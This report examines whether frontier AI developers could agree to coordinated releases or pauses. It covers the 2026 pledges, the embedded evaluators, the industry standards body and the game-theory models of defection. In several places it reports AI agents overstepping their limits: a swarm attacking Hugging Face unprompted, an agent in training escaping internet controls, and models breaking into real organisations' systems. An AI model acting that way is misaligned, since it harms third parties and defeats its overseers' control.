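# Could frontier AI developers agree to coordinate releases or halt together?

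## What developers would be agreeing to

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. During 2026 the heads and chief scientists of most of these companies said that AI may soon improve faster than anyone can make it safe, and that any company would lose too much by slowing down alone. An agreement might let them slow down together. It could govern when each company releases a new model, or require all of them to stop some of their work for a while. Whether such an agreement could hold is a separate question from whether slowing down is wise, but the two are connected because a company that thinks slowing down is unwise will not sign.

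Frontier developers train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 most lists include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) usually appear as well. The group has no clear boundary. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, referred to "the four biggest AI labs" when those labs endorsed a slower pace that September. Two months earlier, the signers of a statement by employees of "frontier AI companies" had included people at Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Thinking Machines. An agreement would need a definite list of parties, and a strong company just outside the list would gain a good deal while the others waited.

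Such a company is a follower, meaning a developer behind the frontier that gains ground when the leaders slow down. The best-known followers are Chinese, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and many of their models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the parameters and run them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of the latest essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that he thinks the leading American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and seldom more than six months to a year ahead of Chinese developers. If he is right, American companies that agreed to wait together would have a year at most before a company outside the agreement caught up.

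### The stages at which a company can hold back

Work on a model starts with research, much of it small experiments to find better methods. The developer then pre-trains the model on an enormous dataset, which gives it its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Internal deployment is use of the model by the company's own staff, before or instead of a public release. A limited release gives access to chosen customers, and a public release gives it to almost anyone. Releasing the weights gives out the model's parameters, after which the developer cannot take the model back.

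These stages overlap. A large developer may sell one model, try out a second on its own staff and pre-train a third in the same month, so delaying one stage does not stop the others.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would begin pre-training its next model in January instead of November. The delay was meant to allow time for better security and better alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends), as reported in Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei conceded that they would make up some of the lost time, UA.News notes. Anthropic also kept selling its models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that the company had already disclosed the delay in a share prospectus of 26 October and then released two new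 models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Anthropic did hold back the general release of some newer models. But a rival that had agreed to "delay pre-training" on these terms would have kept most of its business and laboratory running.

An agreement to hold back releases would leave another gap, because developers could still use unreleased models internally. By the same commentator's account, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public between February and June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's own staff were using the model during that time. In March Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees, and the median respondent guessed that an early version of Mythos let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 Anthropic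 essay that reported the poll, put the true gain somewhat lower. Willison (2026), a software developer who opposes slowing down, concluded that month that anyone who fears AI speeding up AI research should want the lab with the best model to keep it out of its own frontier research while everyone else has access. An agreement that covered only releases could do nearly the reverse, by letting the lab use the model in its research while the public had no access.

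### Four kinds of arrangement

Newspapers tend to use the word "pause" for at least four arrangements, which differ greatly in how much they require of a company.

In a coordinated release, rival developers agree on when, in what order or under what conditions to make new models available. Suppose two companies each have a finished model that can find unknown flaws in common software. They agree that neither will sell access until the makers of that software have had ninety days to repair it. Each loses three months of sales, but neither loses customers to the other, and neither has to stop training models. In the summer of 2026, the American government imposed something similar without the companies' agreement. It suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and made OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,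 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A standstill goes further, because the parties stop specified work, such as large training runs, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The event that starts it is called the trigger. In the best-known version, set out in 2023 in *Coordinated Pausing*, the trigger is a test result. If one company finds that its model has a dangerous capability, such as real skill at helping to build a biological weapon, the other companies stop along with it. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this is little evidence of what companies would do while a rival kept going. OpenAI did stop training and evaluating most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model got round its safeguards and onto the internet, and the company said that stopping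 hurt it competitively, Business Standard reports. For this to have been a standstill, Google and Anthropic would also have had to stop because of OpenAI's accident.

Pacing means slowing frontier development on purpose without stopping it. Anthropic adopted a small rule of this kind in November. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Rivals could also agree on a common waiting period. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed another form of pacing, a shared limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

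The least demanding arrangement doesn't require any developer to slow down for now. Companies and governments build what a halt would require, such as a way to check from outside what a data centre is computing, without deciding when or whether to use it. Of the four arrangements, this is the only one so far for which large numbers of employees at competing companies have signed a joint statement.

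### Why developers want to act together

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the length of tasks AI models can reliably finish on their own had been doubling about every four months. If this trend continues far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. Anthropic claimed only that this could happen before most institutions were ready, not that it had happened or was inevitable. More time would therefore probably be good. But a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe, and a pause by one lab would do little except change who was in front. So Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That promise depends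 on who must take part, what would trigger a slowdown or pause, and what would count as proof.

The figures come from inside the company, and some of them make it look good. Anthropic itself says its most striking figure, an eightfold rise in code merged per engineer, almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The more serious doubt for an agreement is about the promise, which requires nothing of Anthropic until someone else acts. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing, since Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing only days before. This doesn't show that the stated reasons are insincere, since a company can both fear an accident and want a high share price. But a rival that sees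 the offer as marketing has no reason to respond to it.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the competing companies made a joint appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, both technical and governmental, but did not ask anybody to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause but that "they don't want a pause".

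*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy made on the day of publication, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August, Willison put the total at 1,324. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text as companies. A rough estimate based on LinkedIn staff totals, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, puts the signatories at 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The same blogger noted that Musk's company was conspicuously absent.

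Seventy of the early signatories left personal comments, which show that they agreed on little else. Some want a slowdown soon. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expects any attempt at pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.

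People at the labs also disagree about who should be in charge. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thinks the risks are too serious for voluntary commitments and wants binding rules now, whereas Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes that whatever tools the government develops will not be "expansive or excessive". Luke Drago, also of Thinking Machines, worries that many proposals for a pause would leave control of AI in a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules for public models alone "may slow access without slowing the frontier", which is also the difficulty with release agreements. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thinks coordination among American labs is feasible and sees the arms race with China as the much larger threat, while Michael Thiessen of Google believes China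 has already shown that it wants to cooperate.

The seventy people who commented chose to do so, and the other thousand or so signatories may hold milder or stronger views. Still, the comments suggest that the text drew so many names because it left these matters open. thezvi, who admires the statement, says one of its key phrases is deliberately ambiguous. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained of "softpedaling". The signatures are decent evidence that people in rival companies would help build a way to slow or halt development, but much weaker evidence that they would accept any particular rule for when to use it.

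Many people object to slowing down. Delay would postpone AI's benefits, which for Amodei include advances in medicine and science and less poverty. It would also threaten a lot of money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the American stock market that depends on the AI story at roughly 40%. Others suspect the leading labs of wanting to protect their position. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", arguing that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small firms cannot, Ya Libnan reports. And if American companies slow down while Chinese ones do not, the frontier may move to China. Amodei accepts enough of these objections to reject a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", a phrase that Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes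 in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The United States should therefore, in Lifland's view, pause AI research as soon as it can, use the time to negotiate an international deal, and resume slowly if the talks fail.

An agreement has to last among people who have not settled that argument, which requires five conditions. Each company must expect to do better by keeping its word than by breaking it. The other parties must be able to detect breaches soon enough to respond. The deal must be lawful, which is far from obvious when competitors agree to hold back their products. Outsiders must not overtake the parties while they wait. Finally, governments must tolerate the arrangement, including those that see AI as a contest with one another.

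## What developers have agreed and done so far

As far as the public record shows, no two frontier developers have agreed to delay a model or stop a training run. They have agreed to many smaller things, and several have stopped part of their own work unilaterally. How much these acts bear on a future agreement depends on how much the company gave up and whether its decision depended on rivals. A company gives up almost nothing by sharing a security warning and a good deal by shelving a finished model, but if it would have shelved the model whatever its rivals did, the decision is poor evidence of what it would do under an agreement.

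In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published the first well-known call for a joint halt, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, with governments imposing one if the companies did not act quickly. This was far more than companies have offered since. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. No laboratory paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and Musk launched xAI in July.

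The letter gave companies no way to check on one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different reason why a pause made little sense then: nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give researchers plenty to work on, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His company did not pause in 2023, so he has an interest in making this argument. The argument also bears on what companies would accept, because a company will give up more for extra time if it knows how to use it.

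### Sharing warnings and test results

Developers have cooperated most readily where they had to give up little. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and good practice, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement among its members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Elon Musk's xAI was not a member. The agreement is voluntary, and members share this information privately, so outsiders cannot tell how much they have shared.

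In 2026 American developers also began to cooperate against distillation by Chinese developers. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it lets a follower catch up cheaply. Each American company has a commercial reason to help, since a warning about suspicious accounts protects everyone's models and hurts competitors outside the group. A standstill would need a similar confidential channel, but its members would have to report things that embarrassed them, which is much harder to ask.

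At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. Each company promised to publish a policy stating which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later counted twelve companies with a published policy, so many of the signatories appear to have kept that part of the promise. But each company sets its own threshold and decides for itself whether it has crossed it, nobody can penalise a company for breaking its promise to stop, and a company that stops cannot require the others to do the same.

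In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic's testers found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's found that Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. At about the same time Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that the team had broken the terms of service. It is encouraging that the two companies could publish unflattering results about each other during a dispute. Neither company gave up much, though, because the models were already on sale. Under an agreement to wait, each side would have to show its unreleased models to the other or to an inspector both trusted.

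### The statements of September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of the leading developers endorsed a slower pace one after another, beginning with Amodei in an essay. He gave two reasons for writing it. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

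His plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would embed outside evaluators with continuing, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as possible. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals.

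The replies came the same day, at times recorded by Berkowitz. Within about an hour of the essay, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", although he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 Eastern time, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said that the details needed working through. None of these replies included a date, a rate of progress or a list of work to stop. Altman also said in an interview that day that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That decision may have cost OpenAI a good deal, but it did not oblige Anthropic or Google to do anything.

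Agreeing in public required little of anyone at the time, although plaintiffs have since brought an antitrust suit over the statements. Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. Altman seemed to accept part of the challenge. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of anything OpenAI can do by itself, but a joint commitment is different, and Altman did not offer one, such as a promise to Google that neither company would release a model before March.

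Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated approach and wants to leave safety to each company, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that he thinks companies already have the right incentives, because people will not want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm their systems do. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and had not asked anyone else to delay theirs. Zuckerberg also said that Meta had committed to spending most of its computing power on products for people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, and that other labs could do the same.

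The Muse delay is an example of a large developer accepting a disadvantage without any agreement. But the argument works best for failures that customers notice. The people at Hugging Face were not users of the agents that attacked them, and liability helps only if a court can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. Zuckerberg's position also makes any agreement harder in practice. A company that slows down only for its own reasons may do so often, but its rivals cannot know when and have nothing to offer in exchange.

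### Letting evaluators in

The pledge to admit evaluators is easier to check than the rest, because outsiders can see who got in and on what terms. Anthropic acted on it in about a month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for cuts only in certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

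METR may also explain publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, which makes it harder for Anthropic to hide a finding by redacting it. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, describes three tiers of access. Only METR's six researchers are in the top tier so far, so Anthropic has kept its pledge with just one organisation. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may publish without approval. In the lowest tier, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

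Altman called the idea great in September and said that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on what each assessment requires, they will see some of what OpenAI's own researchers see, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and assess the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

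OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators are tighter than Anthropic's. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months under "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

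Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz notes that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

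OpenAI responds that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, so he has a grievance, but he also knows the work. It seems fair to conclude, as Mowshowitz does, that the assessors are good and the investigations valuable, but that the terms do not amount to employee-like access.

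This episode is the closest on record to one rival taking on a burden because another had done so first, but the cause is uncertain. In the same week, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, and OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments to the White House, not as delivery on Altman's pledge. The two companies had also never agreed on a common text. Each decided for itself what "employee-like" meant, and OpenAI, which moved second, chose a less demanding version. How much such evaluators could detect is a separate problem, but a standstill that let each party define its central terms would probably weaken in the same way.

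### A standards body, an accord and a call

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and tentatively planned to call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

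According to the reporting, the Authority is still only a plan, though some accounts treat it as already running. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and that the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive. The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Developers have nothing to comply with until it has a chief executive or a published standard.

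The Authority would test models before release, so it could also coordinate releases. If its members promised not to sell a model until it had passed, the Authority would in effect control their launch dates. But nobody has set out what it could do to a member that launched anyway. FINRA can fine and expel brokers, but unlike the Authority, it is supervised by a federal agency, and American law requires most brokers to belong to it. The developers originally wanted federal oversight, Stan writes, but lost it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without it, a developer could presumably leave whenever membership became burdensome.

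Smaller companies have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He says he objects to who would write the guardrails, not to the guardrails themselves. His objection is a problem for the founders because their three-member body cannot hold back a fourth company's release. Admitting more members could improve coordination but would make it harder to agree on a strict standard.

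On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a White House accord. It included the companies missing from the planned Authority and had the president's approval. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the text has four points and centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The signatories had very different views of the danger. Two weeks earlier Nvidia's Jensen Huang had called predictions of disaster irresponsible, and Zuckerberg had just rejected a coordinated slowdown. All of them could sign because the reported terms don't limit how fast they develop models.

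The Accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set some, which CNA lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Each is also to announce by then how it will introduce controls that keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. The companies are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet by the same date to review compliance.

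The sequence is a little odd, since the auditors are due a month before the standards. No one had finished defining the "critical areas" that the controls are to cover, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the American outlet Semafor. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Still, the deadlines make failure visible, because in January anyone will be able to ask which of the six companies has an auditor. A company that cannot meet that requirement would be a poor partner in anything more demanding.

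The Paris call for AI safety and security, published in November, comes closer to a duty to stop. Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) endorsed it, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. BetaKit reports that the companies committed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down their systems when things go wrong "to prevent cascading systemic risks and to formulate collective responses". They also agreed to disclose what their frontier models can do and to develop common technical standards.

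A company that shuts down a system during an accident is mostly protecting itself, since it would otherwise be held responsible for the damage. The reported terms do not require its rivals to stop as well, although the phrase about collective responses would let the parties add such a rule later. When BetaKit reported on the call, Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed it, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce it. Cohere's signature suggests that Gomez meant what he said about guardrails, at least when Canada and France are also taking part. Of the frontier developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part in the planned Authority, the Accord and the Paris call.

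### Companies that stopped by themselves

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond signing statements and stopped some of their work. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had paused internal work on its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever that work did not meet stronger security controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 18 August, it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

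On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, had stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July.

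The wider halt at OpenAI came in late September, after an agent in training got past the company's internet controls. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September. ITPro also covered the decision. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope it was authorised to work in. Shelving it is probably the most expensive act of restraint on record, since OpenAI had already paid to build the model and planned its launch.

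Each of these decisions followed an accident or a bad test result at the company that made it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made its pause conditional on what the other did, and each decided for itself when to resume. The same is true of Meta's delay of Muse and of Anthropic's postponement of pre-training in November. These episodes show that a large developer can interrupt major training work at short notice and survive. They are also some evidence that a dangerous test result would trigger a pause at the company that obtained it. It is harder to tell whether it would also lead a rival with no accident of its own to pause, and the best available evidence is what the rivals did in those weeks.

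### Whether anyone waited

The table pairs launches by frontier developers in August and September 2026 with what a competitor had just stopped or disclosed. Press reports from the time cover the launches: Hindustan Times (Muse Glimmer), 9to5Mac (Grok 4.6 and Fable 5.1), iClarified (Gemini 3.8 Flash), AFP (GPT-6 Astra), Reuters (Opus 5.5), ASCII.jp (Sonnet 5.5) and 9to5Google (Gemini 4 Argon).

| Date in 2026 | Launch | What a competitor had just stopped or disclosed |
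|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Meta: Muse Glimmer (open-weight) | OpenAI's pause of some internal Astra work, 3 days earlier |
| 12 August | SpaceXAI: Grok 4.6 | The same pause at OpenAI, 5 days earlier |
| 1 September | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI's largest run, on hold until 4 days earlier |
| 2 September | Google: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Anthropic's disclosure of its own pause, 2 days earlier |
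| 3 September | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (selected customers first) | Anthropic's disclosure, 3 days earlier |
| 22 September | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 | An escape by an OpenAI agent in training, 2 days earlier and not yet widely known |
| 28 September | Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 5.5 | OpenAI's wider halt, public for about 3 days; news the same day that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 September | Google: Gemini 4 Argon (restricted access at first) | The same halt, public for about 5 days; the shelving, 2 days earlier |

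No developer visibly delayed a release. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace, and Sonnet 5.5 within days of OpenAI's halt becoming public. Google released its new flagship two days later. Anthropic also launched Fable 5.1 the day after disclosing that it had suspended some of its own training.

Anthropic and Google broke no promise, because no agreement to wait existed, and their conduct is weak evidence of how they would behave under one. Launches also take months to prepare. Google had presumably chosen its week for Argon long before OpenAI's agent escaped, and a company that cancels a launch because of a rival's accident disappoints customers for no certain gain in safety. The table does show the position of a company that stops alone. In September, OpenAI watched two competitors launch three models within nine days. Its managers will expect the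 same next time unless competitors have promised to wait.

Launch dates can also suggest a pause that did not happen. Google was training Gemini in the six months after the open letter of 2023, although no laboratory released a model clearly more powerful than GPT-4 in that time. Real delays can be just as hard to see, and a company that quietly held a model back for three weeks in September 2026 would not appear in the table. An outsider would need companies' planned release dates to tell whether anyone waited, and companies rarely publish them. OpenAI's October date for GPT-6.1 Astra did become known, and OpenAI abandoned it because of the model's own behaviour.

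## Why a developer would break an agreement

Even if OpenAI's competitors had promised to wait during its halt in September 2026, they might have broken the promise. A company that launches while every rival waits has the market to itself, so an agreement makes a launch more profitable for whoever breaks it. Game theorists call it defection when one party breaks an agreement, secretly or openly, while the others comply. How much a company is tempted to defect depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is and how long it could hide the breach.

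### How fear of a disaster changes the game

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to wait or race. In this illustrative example, each earns 6 if both wait and 5 if both race. If only one races, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. Racing also has a probability q of causing a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing. For simplicity, q is the same whether one company races or both do. If either company races, each company's expected payoff is therefore the amount above multiplied by 1 − q.

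A company that puts q at 10% faces these payoffs, with its own first in each cell:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company waits** | 6, 6 | 1.8, 9 |
| **Company races** | 9, 1.8 | 4.5, 4.5 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by racing, whether its rival waits (9 rather than 6) or races (4.5 rather than 1.8). So both race and earn 4.5 each, although they would each earn 6 if both waited.

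If both companies put q at 50%, the payoffs change:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company waits** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Company races** | 5, 1 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to chase a hare. A company that expects its rival to wait now has no reason to cheat, because racing alone brings 5 and waiting together brings 6. If it expects its rival to race, it still races, because racing brings 2.5 and waiting brings 1.

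With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when q passes 40%. This threshold rises with the prize. If racing alone were worth 30 instead of 10, a company would prefer to wait with a rival it trusted only if it put the chance of disaster above 80%. This counts only disasters that would ruin the company itself. An accident that harms only strangers doesn't affect the company's decision unless courts, customers or the managers' consciences make it matter.

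Both companies also have to believe the danger is high. If one puts q at 50% and the other puts it at 10%, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will race as well. Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree publicly about how dangerous AI is, so a company that shares Amodei's view cannot assume that Meta sees the situation as a stag hunt.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who favour racing to artificial general intelligence see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and it disputes that view. It argues that racing carries serious risks for the racer, that the prize may be smaller than people think, and that one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race. The risks and a smaller prize would lower the payoff from racing alone. The third argument means that a company can't treat its rival's choice as fixed. Only the order of the payoffs is meaningful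 in the paper's matrix, as in the tables above, so the matrix can't show which game real developers are in.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identified five factors that make cooperation more likely in games of this kind. To examine a bad case, they mostly assumed that companies care only about profit, though they did not believe this. Under that assumption, a company should cooperate if it is confident enough that its rival will. In the stag hunt above, the threshold is 60%. The table lists the five factors and shows how far the threshold falls when one payoff improves by one point.

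| Factor | Meaning | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company thinks its rival is likely to cooperate | 60%, but the company is likelier to reach it |
| Shared upside | Cooperating together is worth more (7 instead of 6) | 43% |
| Low exposure | A company that waits alone loses less (it gets 2 instead of 1) | 33% |
| Low advantage | Racing against a waiting rival is worth less (4 instead of 5) | 43% |
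| Shared downside | Racing together is worse for both (1.5 instead of 2.5) | 33% |

In this example, protecting a company that waits alone helps more than increasing the reward for waiting together. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A project that believed this would have had less to fear from taking its time.

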